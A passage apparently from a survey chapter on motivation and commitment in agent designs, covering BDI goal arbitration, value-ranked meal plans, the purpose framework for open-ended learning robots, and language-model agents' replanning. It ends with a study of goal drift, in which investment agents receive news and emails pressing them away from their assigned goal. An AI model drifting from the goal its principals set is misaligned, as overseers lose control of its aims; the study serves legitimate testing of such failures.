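The architecture treats desire and intention as two attitudes towards a goal. The agent only desires to pursue a goal while it is waiting, and intends to pursue it once it becomes active. A goal that conflicts with active goals from other motives must keep waiting unless it is urgent. If it has a deadline, it becomes urgent when the agent must start soon to finish in time. Otherwise, it becomes urgent when the intensity of its motive reaches a threshold, unless the agent is already pursuing an alternative that would satisfy the same motive.

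An urgent goal must then beat the active goals it conflicts with on

net utility = *r* × (*U* + 1 − *c*) ÷ 2

where *r* is the probability that the plan will succeed, *U* is the utility of the goal and *c* is the cost of the plan.

Suppose that *r* is 0.9 for both of the robot's errands. The medicine has a utility of 0.9 and a cost of 0.3, so its net utility is 0.72. The reagents have a utility of 0.6 and a cost of 0.2, so their net utility is 0.63. If the threshold is 0.8 and the clinic motive has an intensity of 0.5, the robot continues with the reagent errand, even though the medicine has the higher net utility. If the intensity rises to 0.8, the robot compares the two net utilities and suspends the reagent errand, which returns to the queue once the medicine is delivered. Urgency thus serves as the 1988 override, and the comparison of net utilities serves as deliberation.

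The priority of a motive helps determine which waiting goal the agent considers next, and it can cause the agent to displace an active goal that has no usable plan at the moment. But if the active goal has a plan under way, only net utility determines whether another goal can displace it. An urgent goal must also have a higher net utility than the combined total of all the running goals it would interrupt. If the robot were carrying a letter worth 0.2 as well as the reagents, their total of 0.83 would keep the medicine waiting, however high the priority of supplying the clinic. Once a goal has become urgent, the formula keeps it urgent, even if the motive fades because the clinic finds a spare box.

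The separate record of motives gives the agent a reason to try another goal when the first one fails, which a declarative goal alone does not. If the agent misses the deadline for one goal, it deletes that goal but keeps the alternatives that serve the same motive. If it achieves the goal, it deletes the alternatives too, because it no longer needs them. However, Adel and colleagues don't explain how the agent updates its motives, generates goals from them and calculates utilities, and they leave experiments for future work.

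### Values that rank plans

A value, such as health, is more general than a motive with a list of goals, because it applies to any plan that affects it. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) uses values to choose between plans for the same goal. Its example is a robot that provides meals for an elderly person. The robot can offer toast, a frozen meal, or a pizza from either a local shop or a cheaper multinational chain.

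Each value *v* has a target, *T*(*v*), and a current level of satisfaction, *S*(*v*). The level falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The current importance of the value is

*CI*(*v*) = *sal*(*v*, *g*) × *f*(*T*(*v*) − *S*(*v*))

where *sal*(*v*, *g*) is how much the value matters to the goal *g*, and *f* turns the shortfall into a weight. The programmer annotates plans with their effects on each value, and the robot chooses the combination of plans with the best weighted total. Adding up the annotations for each meal gives these effects, in which "wishes" means how much the user wants the meal:

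| Meal | Wishes | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Chain pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Local pizza, on foot | +20 | −1 | −20 | +10 |
| Local pizza, by car | +20 | −5 | −20 | +7 |

The rest of the calculation needs invented numbers. Suppose that the weight of each value is simply its shortfall, or zero if it has reached its target. The user has plenty of money, so wealth has no weight. On the first day, the shortfalls are 12 for wishes, 10 for health and 3 for sustainability. Every level falls by 12 a day, and the weather is good enough to walk. The frozen meal then scores (12 × 10) + (10 × 10) + (3 × 15) = 265. The best score each day is in bold:

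| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfalls (wishes, health, sustainability) | 12, 10, 3 | 14, 12, 0 | 6, 25, 2 |
| Toast | 20 | −50 | −180 |
| Frozen meal | **265** | 260 | **340** |
| Chain pizza | 175 | 220 | −15 |
| Local pizza, on foot | 260 | **268** | 115 |
| Local pizza, by car | 211 | 220 | 9 |

The robot serves the frozen meal on the first day, partly because sustainability is below its target. The meal makes up that shortfall, so on the second day the robot chooses the local pizza by a narrow margin. The pizza satisfies the user's wishes but does nothing for health, so on the third day the robot chooses the frozen meal by a wide margin. Its choices change even though its plans and targets stay the same, whereas a fixed ranking of the plans would produce the same dinner every night.

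The same weights also affect smaller choices. On the second day, concern for health makes the robot prefer walking to driving, even though the pizza itself is unhealthy. When the robot does not know the weather, Cranefield and colleagues' method uses expected values, with good and bad weather equally likely. The local pizza would then average 244 on the second day, and the robot would stay with the frozen meal.

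To build this, they extended the agent language Jason so that a programmer can mark a goal for value-based reasoning. When the goal comes up, the agent calls a separate solver, which searches the tree of possible plans and subgoals and recommends a path. The agent then follows that path as it would any other intention, with a second calculation once it knows the weather. Values therefore influence which intention the robot forms, but a shortfall that grows during the delivery does not make the robot turn back.

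### Needs in a conversational agent

In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (June 2026), Mikeda and Goertzel credit BDI with a clear vocabulary but object that it doesn't explain where desires come from or how their strength changes. Their design starts from needs. Because the agent mainly talks, its needs include being competent, reducing uncertainty, caring for the user and staying within legitimate bounds. The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable range without maximising any, so it should not become endlessly solicitous. The urge to meet a need depends on the need's importance and how far it has fallen short, and a large shortfall can increase the urge disproportionately.

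Needs also set six "modulators", such as arousal and focus, which control how the agent thinks without changing its goals. High focus, for example, makes it keep its active goals for longer. The agent then interprets the situation, lists possible actions, scores them, carries one out and compares the result with what it expected. These actions are general types, such as "empathise", "ask for clarification" and "stay silent", and the agent produces wording only after choosing one.

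The paper describes two agents that share this machinery but differ in their weights and available actions. The first is a meditation companion. When a student comes to it in distress, its need to care rises, so it empathises before guiding the student's breathing. The second is a research assistant, which a user asks for a summary of the literature on sleep and memory. The request is so broad that the need to reduce uncertainty dominates, so the assistant asks a question before it searches.

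Mikeda and Goertzel did not test the architecture. They present it as a partly formalised synthesis, not a complete implemented system, and their two examples describe what such agents would do. They acknowledge that they have not fully worked out how to represent values and legitimacy.

One formula shows why a test would be useful. The agent scores an action by adding up a term for each goal:

score = Σᵢ *wᵢ* × *Cᵢ* × (1 − *Dᵢ*)

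Here *wᵢ* is the weight of goal *i*, *Cᵢ* is the geometric mean of the considerations in the action's favour, and *Dᵢ* is the objection to it. (The original allows several objections to each goal and multiplies their effects.) In the paper, a strong objection, especially one about safety or legitimacy, is meant to work almost like a veto, but in the formula it cancels only the term for its own goal. Suppose care and legitimacy each have a weight of 1. One action scores 0.9 for care but meets a total objection under legitimacy, so its score is 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. Another scores 0.4 for each goal and meets no objection, so its score is 0.8 and the agent picks the first action, despite its illegitimacy. To get a real veto, the designer would have to enter the objection under every goal or apply it to the whole sum.

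The design also has little that corresponds to Bratman's intentions. Mikeda and Goertzel liken its actions to BDI intentions, but the agent chooses an action afresh on each cycle. A final step limits how far its motivational state can move at once, which prevents sudden swings but does not commit the agent to a particular plan. If the research assistant has decided to compare three papers over the next few turns, high focus may help it continue, but no stage of the cycle rules out options because they conflict with that decision.

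### Whether the conflict has only moved

A critic could say that these designs only move each conflict into the designer's choice of rankings and numbers, without resolving it. The agent visits his mother because a designer ranked obligations above intentions. The agent chooses the pizza on the second day because someone entered +20 for the user's wishes. If the programmer had entered +19, the pizza would have scored 254 and lost to the frozen meal, and the architecture provides no way to tell which number is right.

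Jan Broersen, one of BOID's designers, later took up part of this criticism. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) write in *BOID\** that the original architecture leaves the reasoning behind its priorities implicit. Their example is an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a drowning child on the way. BOID can give the right answer if the designer ranks the rule about drowning children above the rule about promises, but the architecture doesn't include a reason for that ranking.

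BOID\* adds rules that run from a purpose to an action, such as "in order to save a life, help the child" and "in order not to break promises, meet the friend". The agent reasons backwards from each purpose and compares the purposes themselves. Saving a life ranks above keeping promises, so the agent forms the intention to help and lowers the priority of the lunch to zero. If an intention turns out to be impossible, the agent deletes it altogether. BOID\* also works out the agent's aims separately from what it expects to happen, so the dental patient's pain and visit no longer appear in one list.

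This gives a better explanation of the choice, but the designer still has to tell the agent that lives matter more than promises. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace priorities with rules that specify when one kind of motive matters more than another. Under such rules, a hospital visit could outrank the cinema while an ordinary visit does not. The rules could also conflict, and the designer would then have to rank them too.

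Arrow's theorem suggests that the critic is asking for too much. If no method of combining an agent's motives can satisfy every reasonable condition, any design has to favour some motives over others at some point. Ordinary BDI programs also do this, often through the order in which the programmer happened to list the recipes. It is therefore more useful to compare designs by whether a designer can find and change the priorities or they are scattered through the code.

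Separate components save the designer from ranking individual rules. An agent with ten obligations, ten intentions and ten desires has 300 pairs of rules from different components that might conflict. Ordering the three components settles all of them, and a new desire needs no ranking of its own. The saving shrinks as the designer makes exceptions. BOID's general definition lets each rule have its own priority, and a designer who used this to send the stable agent to the hospital but not to an ordinary visit would be ranking individual rules again.

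Cranefield and colleagues reply that values are worth separating because people already have them. Psychological research suggests that people share a set of basic values, differ in the priority they give to each, and keep those priorities fairly stable over their lives. A user who knows the robot's values should therefore be able to understand its decisions in many situations and predict new ones. The meal example suggests that its decisions will be easier to understand than to predict. "You had not had what you really wanted for a while" is a fair explanation of the pizza on the second day. But to predict it, the user would have had to know the annotations and shortfalls well enough to see the 8-point difference between 268 and 260.

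## The purpose framework for open-ended learning robots

The meal robot's programmer had to write and annotate every plan in advance. Nobody can do that for a robot that will learn new skills in places its designers have never seen. The designers still want it to learn useful things and not hurt anyone, so they have to specify what they want without naming the goals the robot will pursue to achieve it. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this.

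### Open-ended learning

Researchers define *open-ended learning* in several ways. *DREAM Architecture* (2020) requires a system to be able to learn a task when its designer knew neither the task nor the surroundings, and to transfer knowledge between learning sessions. Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found no consensus on how the term differs from "lifelong" or "continual" learning. The elementary property they identify is that the process produces, from time to time and without end, things such as goals or observations that an observer considers novel.

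An open-ended learning robot sets its own goals. It usually relies on *intrinsic motivations*, which are algorithms that reward it for novelty, surprise or growing competence, whether or not anyone has given it a task. A robot arm might discover that it can knock over a cup, make that a goal, and practise until it succeeds every time.

Baldassarre and colleagues describe the usual ideal in two phases. The robot first explores on its own, and then people give it tasks it did not know about while exploring. The best settings for its controller are

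*θ*\* = the *θ* that maximises E[*R*(*g*)]

Here *θ* stands for the controller's parameters, *g* is a goal drawn from all those possible in the environment, *R*(*g*) is the robot's reward for its performance on that goal, and E denotes the average. The robot's policy takes the goal and the current state as inputs.

This average includes goals that no user cares about. Suppose a robot has 1,000 hours to explore and could learn 500 skills, of which its owner would use 20. If it divides its time evenly, it practises each skill for two hours and spends 960 hours on the other 480. With guidance, it could practise each useful skill for 50 hours. Guidance might also stop it from knocking over cups. Baldassarre and colleagues use the term *autonomy-alignment problem* for the difficulty of keeping a robot's learning useful and its behaviour acceptable without giving up the benefits of its autonomy.

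### Purposes, desires and goals

The framework has three levels. A *purpose* is what a designer or user wants the robot to learn, do or avoid, wherever it is. A *desire* is the robot's internal representation of a purpose. (The paper's 2025 revision mostly calls this a "robot purpose", but its conclusion still uses "desire", which is harder to confuse with the human purpose.) Designers build in some desires, called *needs*, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot acquires others, called *missions*, such as sorting fruit into containers. *Goals* belong to a particular *domain*, which consists of the robot's surroundings and its body.

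The formal definitions are simpler for one person, one robot and one purpose, without the paper's indices. The person has an *encoding space* *E*ₕ, a set of abstract descriptions of situations, and a function *u*ₕ that gives each description a utility. The purpose is the set of descriptions that matter to the person, for better or worse:

*P* = {*e* ∈ *E*ₕ : *u*ₕ(*e*) ≠ 0}

A function *v*ₕ turns each state *s* of a domain into an observation *o*, which is what the person sees. Another function, *k*ₕ, turns the observation into a description. The person's goal in domain *d* is the set of observations that fit the purpose, and the *state-goal* is the set of states that produce those observations:

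*G*ₕ(*d*) = {*o* : *k*ₕ(*o*) ∈ *P*}

*Z*ₕ(*d*) = {*s* : *v*ₕ(*s*) ∈ *G*ₕ(*d*)}

The robot has its own encoding space *E*ᵣ and its own functions *u*ᵣ, *v*ᵣ and *k*ᵣ. For a need, *N*, the designers write the utility function by hand. A mission, *M*, depends on a function *t* that translates the robot's descriptions into the person's:

*N* = {*e* ∈ *E*ᵣ : *u*ᵣ(*e*) ≠ 0}

*M* = {*e* ∈ *E*ᵣ : *t*(*e*) ∈ *P*}, with *u*ᵣ(*e*) = *u*ₕ(*t*(*e*))

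If *D* is either kind of desire, the robot's goal and state-goal are

*G*ᵣ(*d*) = {*o* : *k*ᵣ(*o*) ∈ *D*}

*Z*ᵣ(*d*) = {*s* : *v*ᵣ(*s*) ∈ *G*ᵣ(*d*)}

Person and robot are *aligned* on a purpose when *Z*ₕ(*d*) and *Z*ᵣ(*d*) are the same set. They may see and describe the world quite differently, as long as the same states satisfy both. A "goal" here is a set of observations that would satisfy a desire, whether or not the robot has decided to pursue any of them. (In the paper, *v* returns a probability for each observation, which allows for unreliable sensors. The state-goal definition then works as written only if each state leads to one definite observation.)

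Under these definitions, a robot could count as aligned even if it sought exactly what its designers wanted it to avoid. *P* includes outcomes that the person dislikes, so that a user can forbid things. If designers wrote a need with the sign of every utility reversed, the two state-goals would therefore still be the same. Missions avoid this problem because they inherit the person's utilities. A test of alignment for needs would have to compare utilities as well as sets.

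### One purpose in two domains

Baldassarre and colleagues use the example of sorting fruit. To make this example exact, suppose a description is a single number *e*, the share of the fruit that lies in a container with only its own kind. The user gives *e* = 1 a utility of 1 and every other value a utility of 0, and the robot has acquired a matching mission.

| | Shop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Three bananas, two pineapples, a basket and a crate | Four apples, two pears, a pot and a plate |
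| Desire | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1 |
| Not yet a goal | One pineapple on the floor, the rest sorted (*e* = 4/5) | One pear on the table, the rest sorted (*e* = 5/6) |
| Goal | Bananas in the basket and pineapples in the crate, or the reverse | Apples in the pot and pears on the plate, or the reverse |

When the robot moves from the shop to the kitchen, all its goals change but its desire stays the same. Keeping the desire the same depends heavily on *k*ᵣ, the function that turns what the robot sees into a value of *e*. The paper gives this function no index for the domain, so a single function has to recognise fruit and containers everywhere the robot might go. If the function classifies a pineapple as a pot plant, the robot will consider the shop tidy with a pineapple on the floor, although there is nothing wrong with its desire.

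### Aligning desires with purposes

Alignment fails when the robot's desire and the user's purpose select different states. For example, someone who says "sort the fruit" may want the ripe fruit separated from the unripe. By definition, a mission matches the purpose if *t* translates correctly, but nobody can simply give the robot a correct *t*.

The paper suggests three ways to bring the robot's desire close to the human purpose. Designers can hardwire the desire, if they can describe the purpose accurately before they know where the robot will work. Users can state the purpose in language, but words are ambiguous and the robot may need a lot of feedback to interpret them. The robot can also generalise from goals the user approves of, but this takes up the user's time and the robot may generalise wrongly. For example, if the user approves of putting bananas in the basket and pineapples in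 the crate, the robot could infer that it should sort fruit by kind or that it should put the heavier fruit in the crate.

Users also differ in how many states in the state-goal they need the robot to be able to reach. A shopkeeper who wants the fruit sorted by closing time only needs the robot to reach at least one of them with a competence above some threshold. A user who wants the robot to learn to handle fruit, so that it can do particular jobs later, needs it to pass the threshold for every state. Baldassarre and colleagues propose training the shopkeeper's robot to maximise its best competence at any goal observation, and the second user's robot to maximise its average competence over all of them.

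The average does not quite match what the second user wants. Suppose one robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time at three arrangements of fruit and never at a fourth, and another succeeds 60 per cent of the time at all four. With a threshold of 50 per cent, only the second robot is good enough. But the first has the higher average, 67.5 per cent, so the proposed training would favour it.

### Grounding purposes in goals

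If a desire names no particular objects, the robot has to *ground* it before acting on it in a particular kitchen, by finding states there that would satisfy it. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that the robot recognise the objects in view, identify the relevant ones, and generate candidate goals by probabilistic inference, simulation or planning. They only sketch this process and do not choose between the three methods.

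Grounding can fail even if the robot recognises everything. Suppose the kitchen contains three kinds of fruit and only two containers. No arrangement gives *e* = 1, so the robot has no goal and no reason to sort anything. The user could instead make the utility equal to *e*, so that the robot sorts as much as it can. But then any observation with even one sorted apple has a non-zero utility and so belongs to the goal.

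That matters for another problem in the paper, *competence acquisition*, or how the robot learns the skills its goals require. The paper suggests two rewards the robot could give itself. The first is 1 for any observation in the goal and 0 otherwise. With the graded utility, the robot would get the full reward for one sorted apple, and also for forbidden outcomes if the purpose included them. The second reward equals the utility of the observation, which avoids both errors.

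### Arbitrating between desires

A robot with several desires has to decide which to serve. The paper gives each desire *i* a priority *wᵢ* and offers several ways to use it. The robot can follow a strict order, serving the highest priority first. When desires are compatible, it can aim for the situation with the highest total Σ *wᵢuᵢ*(*eᵢ*), where *eᵢ* is its description of the situation for that desire. When they are incompatible, it can choose between them at random, with better odds for those that have a higher priority and utility:

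probability of choosing *i* = exp(*βwᵢuᵢ*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*βwⱼuⱼ*)

In this formula, *uᵢ* is the current utility of desire *i*, the sum is over all desires, and a larger *β* makes the robot more likely to choose the desire with the highest score.

Baldassarre and colleagues advise changing the balance between desires by adjusting their priorities rather than the utilities. Utilities rank the outcomes within a desire, so raising some of them could change which of those outcomes the robot prefers.

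They illustrate arbitration with an imagined household robot. Its need to recharge has a priority of 2, and its mission to be near a smiling person during the day has a priority of 10. It spends the day visiting people and risks running out of power. At night it recharges, but on one trip it passes close to a sleeping person. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night-time visits a negative utility. Now the robot recharges during the day when it needs to and keeps away from people at night.

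Whether a priority of 5 is low enough depends on the scale of the utilities. If both utilities ranged from 0 to 1, a visit would score up to 5 and recharging up to 2, so the robot could still run out of power. But if a visit had a utility of 1, and the utility of recharging rose steadily from 0 with a full battery to 4 with an empty one, recharging would score at most 8. It would never beat the original 10, but it would beat 5 once the battery fell below 37.5 per cent. Cariani raised the same objection to thresholds for desirability.

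The random rule also enforces prohibitions poorly, because it never gives any choice a probability of zero. For safety, the paper recommends a high priority and mentions a strict order as one option. But if any reduction in risk outranks every mission, the robot may never leave its dock, because staying there is safest.

### Experiments

The household trials are a thought experiment, and the framework paper contains no tests on a robot. The paper came out of a European project that planned demonstrators in food and agriculture, education and entertainment, and industry and retail, according to *PILLAR-Robots*, a project page from the Italian cognitive science institute ISTC-CNR. Members of the team have since tested parts of the framework.

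*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) describes a simulated robot arm on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. The user gives the robot a purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". An object detector lists what is on the table, and a language model picks out the objects relevant to the purpose. The arm starts near one of these objects and explores. It earns equally weighted rewards for novelty, for coming within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and for lifting one by at least 5 centimetres.

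They tested the arm on 24 goals, each defined by an image. Six were arm postures, two involved reaching a cube, eight pushing one, and eight picking one up and placing it in a box. They compared their program with LEXA, the curiosity-driven program they had built it on, and with their own reconstruction of ALAN, which rewards the robot for changing its surroundings. They trained LEXA nine times and every other version three times.

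The arm with a purpose did significantly better than both alternatives on goals that involved the relevant cube. It learned to pick up the cube and put it in a box, which neither alternative began to learn. It did somewhat worse with the other cube, and about equally well on postures.

The loss on the other cube suggests that the purpose focused the arm's learning. But the arm also had a reward for lifting, which directly helps with picking things up and which LEXA lacked. A comparison with an arm rewarded for lifting *any* cube would have separated the benefit of the purpose from that of the extra reward. The language model's task was also easy, since "blue objects" nearly states the answer. Because everything happened at one table, the experiment did not test whether a desire can stay the same while the robot moves to a new domain.

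Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, worked on alignment through conversation. Their robot has a built-in need to understand its user, which motivates it to ask for clarification. One language model discusses the request with the user until the user confirms that the model has understood. A second instance turns the agreed purpose into missions with numerical weights. A third model writes a *drive* for each mission, a function that measures the mission's urgency. The drive should be zero only when the robot has fulfilled the mission and rise smoothly as the robot gets further from fulfilling it.

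The researchers wrote 15 vague requests for each of three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. Nine images showed the intended results. They report that the process produced valid missions and behaviour in simulation and on a physical robot.

To test the conversation stage, they used cosine similarity, which compares the meanings of two texts as numerical vectors and gives 1 if they are identical. This may miss small but important mistakes. "From largest to smallest" and "from smallest to largest" contain the same words and may score as nearly identical, although one of these orders is likely to produce a stack that falls over. The user also confirms only the wording of the purpose. The models write the missions and drives afterwards, and a user who can't read the Python expressions has to judge them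 by what the robot does.

The drives also depend on the domain more than the framework allows for desires. The model defines them for a particular robot and its sensors, and the robot's body is part of the domain. A robot with different sensors might keep the same purpose but would need new drives.

### What takes the place of an intention

Baldassarre and colleagues do not mention the BDI model, so this comparison is not theirs. The needs and missions in their framework resemble BDI desires in that they can conflict and the robot need not act on all of them at once. They also partly serve as values, since they last and can be used to rank the outcomes available in any domain. The robot's goals differ more from a BDI agent's, because they include everything that would satisfy a desire, not just what the robot has adopted.

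The definitions include no equivalent of an intention. The closest is the goal *g*, which the policy takes as an input. The robot keeps acting on *g* as long as *g* stays the same, but the framework has no rule for how long *g* should stay the same. The paper's measure of competence is based on trials of a certain length in which the robot tries to reach a goal. A robot that kept *g* until the end of the trial would be as bold as the boldest agent in Tileworld.

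This matters because the rule for choosing between desires is random. Suppose that visiting a person scores 5, recharging scores 4 and *β* is 1. The robot chooses the visit 73 per cent of the time. If it chose again at every step, it would change direction at about four steps in ten and might reach neither the person nor the charger. The paper does not specify how often the robot should choose. A designer could have it choose once and then continue until something important changed, but this would amount to adding an intention and a rule for reconsidering it.

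The framework lets a robot replace its goals without changing the desire above them. If the shop's crate breaks, the robot can look for another container while still desiring to have the fruit sorted. Even if it finds no way to sort the fruit in that shop, it will still have the desire in the next one. This goes further than declarative goals, which outlast failed plans but still describe one particular state to achieve. But if the user changes the purpose and the robot updates its mission, the goals change in every domain.

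The arm that concentrated on blue cubes was worse with green ones, so a robot that switches goals may still need more practice before it can achieve the new one.

Goals can also affect the desire when the robot learns its missions from examples. If the user rejects a tidy arrangement of fruit, the robot has probably misunderstood the purpose and should revise its mission. If the arrangement is impossible because the crate is broken, the robot should keep its mission. The robot loses a goal in both cases, so it needs to record why.

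Baldassarre and colleagues also let a robot create its own missions in support of existing desires. A robot that visits people might give itself the mission of learning to open doors. The definitions don't link this mission to the one it serves, so they give the robot no reason to stop practising on doors if the user cancels the visits. Cohen and Levesque's condition *q* provides such a link for persistent goals.

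A similar difficulty could arise with the drives. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues give "object in hand" as an example of a mission. For a robot putting a cylinder in a basket, holding the cylinder is only a means, and a BDI agent would stop intending to hold it once it was time to let go. If the robot treated holding the cylinder and having it in the basket as two missions, and minimised the weighted total of their drives, letting go would make the drive to hold the cylinder rise again. If holding it had the greater weight, the robot would never put it down.

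## Language-model agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues used language models to write a robot's drives. In many recent agents, a language model also chooses each action. A language model is a program trained to continue text, and engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. Software gives the model a *context*, a text containing the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the context. A delivery robot's context might begin with an instruction to get the reagents to chemistry by three, followed by a list of messages and moves and a plan the model wrote earlier.

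### A plan kept as text

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe a simple agent of this kind. At each step, the model receives its instructions, up to 16 recent observations and its current plan. It may write a new plan, which replaces the old one, and it then writes a single action. In symbols, if *dₜ* is 1 when the agent decides to plan at step *t* and 0 when it does not,

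*pₜ* = a new plan if *dₜ* = 1, and *pₜ*₋₁ if *dₜ* = 0

*aₜ* is drawn from π(*a* | *cₜ*, *pₜ*)

Here *p* is the plan, *a* the action, *c* the context, and π the model's way of choosing actions. The plan only makes some actions more probable than others. If the model followed its plan with 95 per cent probability at each step, it would follow all of a 20-step plan only 36 per cent of the time.

In AgentSpeak(L), by contrast, the interpreter takes the next step from the recipe on the stack, so the agent cannot stray from the recipe partway through. A plain language-model loop also lacks a filter. If the robot's plan includes "chemistry by three" and a message mentions medicine at the library, both are just text in the context, and no separate process checks whether they conflict. The model may detect the conflict, and good models often will, but the design doesn't require it.

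Beliefs have a similar weakness. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with older knowledge-based systems, whose "tell" operation added a fact to a permanent store and could revise whatever conflicted with it. A prompt stating that Google has a new chief executive does not change what the model learned in training. The model can use the statement while it remains in the context, but the next user's session will not include it. Retraining the model on new facts is slow and expensive. For the delivery robot, a message about a blocked corridor would work as a belief until the software dropped it to save space, and a plan based on the message might remain after that.

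A language-model agent is less likely than a PRS agent to lose its goal when its plans fail. The goal is usually in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the context, and a failed plan does not delete them. The risk is instead that the agent's behaviour drifts away from the goal while the goal is still in the context.

### Adding a language model to a BDI design

Designers can try to restore the missing connections by using the model for only part of the agent. Agiollo and Omicini survey agents that use machine learning for at least one part of the BDI cycle, and sort them by whether the learned part handles beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They also include agents whose designers never mention BDI, if the agents' parts correspond to those in the BDI cycle. For instance, an agent that keeps a written description of the world counts as having textual beliefs.

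They find the field fragmented. Many researchers put a model into a generic agent program without using BDI's finer distinctions, and it remains unclear how engineers should use learning methods when designing such systems. Agiollo and Omicini take up a complaint by Ricci and colleagues about *eliminativism*, the tendency to drop notions such as belief and intention once a model seems to work without them. They grant that this may do no harm in a simple system with few agents, but think it undermines the engineering of larger ones. Ricci and colleagues instead propose "generative BDI" architectures, in which generative models help manage beliefs, goals and intentions within an explicit reasoning cycle.

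In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) treats beliefs as the agent's memory, desires as its goals and constraints, and intentions as its active plans and queued calls to software tools. The language model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding software decides whether to adopt them. The software then follows an adopted plan step by step unless something triggers reconsideration, such as new evidence, a failed precondition or too much risk.

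Nowaczyk illustrates this with an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the language model suggests that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the cells, and proposes taking more detailed readings and running a simulation. Another component checks the proposal against known faults and company policy. If the simulation predicts too much risk, a supervisor program authorises a reversible cut in the vehicle's power and alerts the staff. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and calls a person.

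This design puts commitment back into ordinary code, which engineers can inspect. The fleet example is hypothetical, however, and someone still has to decide what counts as new evidence or too much risk, as with the 1988 override.

*Conv-BDI* (Walker, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) adapts the model to conversation. It adds a *purpose*, the developers' reason for building the agent, and *guidelines*, which restrict how the agent behaves. In the paper's example, a patient phones a healthcare assistant for test results, which show a serious condition. The assistant's purpose is to promote patients' well-being. The assistant desires to inform the patient and to prevent needless distress, but a guideline allows it to deliver sensitive news only when a human is involved. It therefore forms the intention to have the doctor break the news, and books an appointment.

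In a system built on a language model, the designer can write all of this into the prompt. Software outside the model can also choose the next kind of action, select the relevant beliefs and pass both to the model, which then writes the text. Walker and colleagues think this information can replace a fixed plan library, since a model can pursue one intention through many different sentences.

Walker and colleagues present Conv-BDI as a way of describing agents. It has no BDI interpreter, and they call for experiments but tested no agent built from it. They apply it to seven existing conversational systems. All seven represent beliefs explicitly, four represent guidelines, and three state a purpose. Four have explicit "desires/intentions", which Walker and colleagues count together. That makes the result hard to interpret, because the difference between a desire and an intention is what separates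 BDI from a list of things to do. One of these four systems has a prompt that describes the task of finding a restaurant and explains which database to query, but doesn't specify when the agent should keep looking and when it should stop.

Walker and colleagues define an intention as a "Desire in Focus". If a user wants a train and a hotel, the agent chooses one to deal with first. This sets the order of the agent's work, but Bratman's traveller also needs some resistance to changing that order. Without that resistance, the agent might switch to the hotel whenever the user mentioned it while the agent was comparing trains.

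### Replanning too often or too rarely

Paglieri and colleagues measured how often a language-model agent should reconsider its plan. They begin with a rule much like the one Schut and Wooldridge used, by which the agent should plan when

E[*V*(*c*, new plan) − *V*(*c*, old plan)] > *C*(tokens) + *C*(latency) + *C*(noise)

*V* is the reward the agent can expect from its situation *c* with a given plan. The costs on the right are the text the model has to generate, the time that passes while it does so, and the instability that comes from changing plans. They describe the last of these as

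*C*(noise) = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*)

where *k* is a constant, *f* is how often the agent plans, and *Q* is the average quality of its plans, between 0 and 1. An agent whose plans have a quality of 0.9 could therefore replan five times as often as one whose plans have a quality of 0.5, for the same loss. (The agent never calculates any of this. The formulas explain what training should teach it.)

They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, two kinds of task. One was Crafter, a survival game on a grid in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures. In the other, the agent had to find its way through a network but could see only the part near it. Some agents never planned, and others planned every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on. Each version played 100 times.

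In both tasks, agents that planned at intermediate intervals did best. The agent that planned at every step doubled back most often in the network. Tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a text adventure showed the same general pattern, although the best interval varied.

These worlds do not change while the agent thinks, which makes the result more surprising than the corresponding result in Tileworld. The simple calculation for Tileworld favoured constant reconsideration if it took no time, but it assumed that each new plan was at least as good as the old one. A language model may write a somewhat different plan each time it is asked, and an agent that keeps switching between two adequate plans may complete neither. Commitment can therefore help even an agent with unlimited time, if its planning is unreliable.

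Telling the model to plan only when necessary did not work, because it tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for the text it generated when planning. This agent did better than one trained in the same two stages without plans. Without the imitation stage, the agent that could plan did worse than the one that could not.

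The trained agent scored 0.387 in Crafter, against 0.379 for the untrained model nearly nine times its size, and generated 85 per cent less text. The comparison slightly favours the trained agent, since only the smaller model had been trained on the game. None of the four trained agents planned at a fixed interval, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit came from choosing well when to plan. The trials of the adaptive agent in Tileworld left the same question open.

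Reinforcement learning raised the share of plans the agent completed from 16 to 20 per cent, and the share it dropped for good reason from 35 to 41 per cent, as judged by a language model. If both are shares of all plans, the agent still abandoned or replaced about two plans in five without good reason. It did follow plans well enough for a person to steer it. When a human wrote the plans, it collected diamonds, which it never did on its own.

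### Drifting from an assigned goal

An agent can also keep working steadily while its goal changes, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by making language models manage the portfolio of an imaginary investment firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The stocks that suited one goal did not suit the other. The agent then received news stories and emails from colleagues that pressed it towards the opposite goal without ordering it to change.

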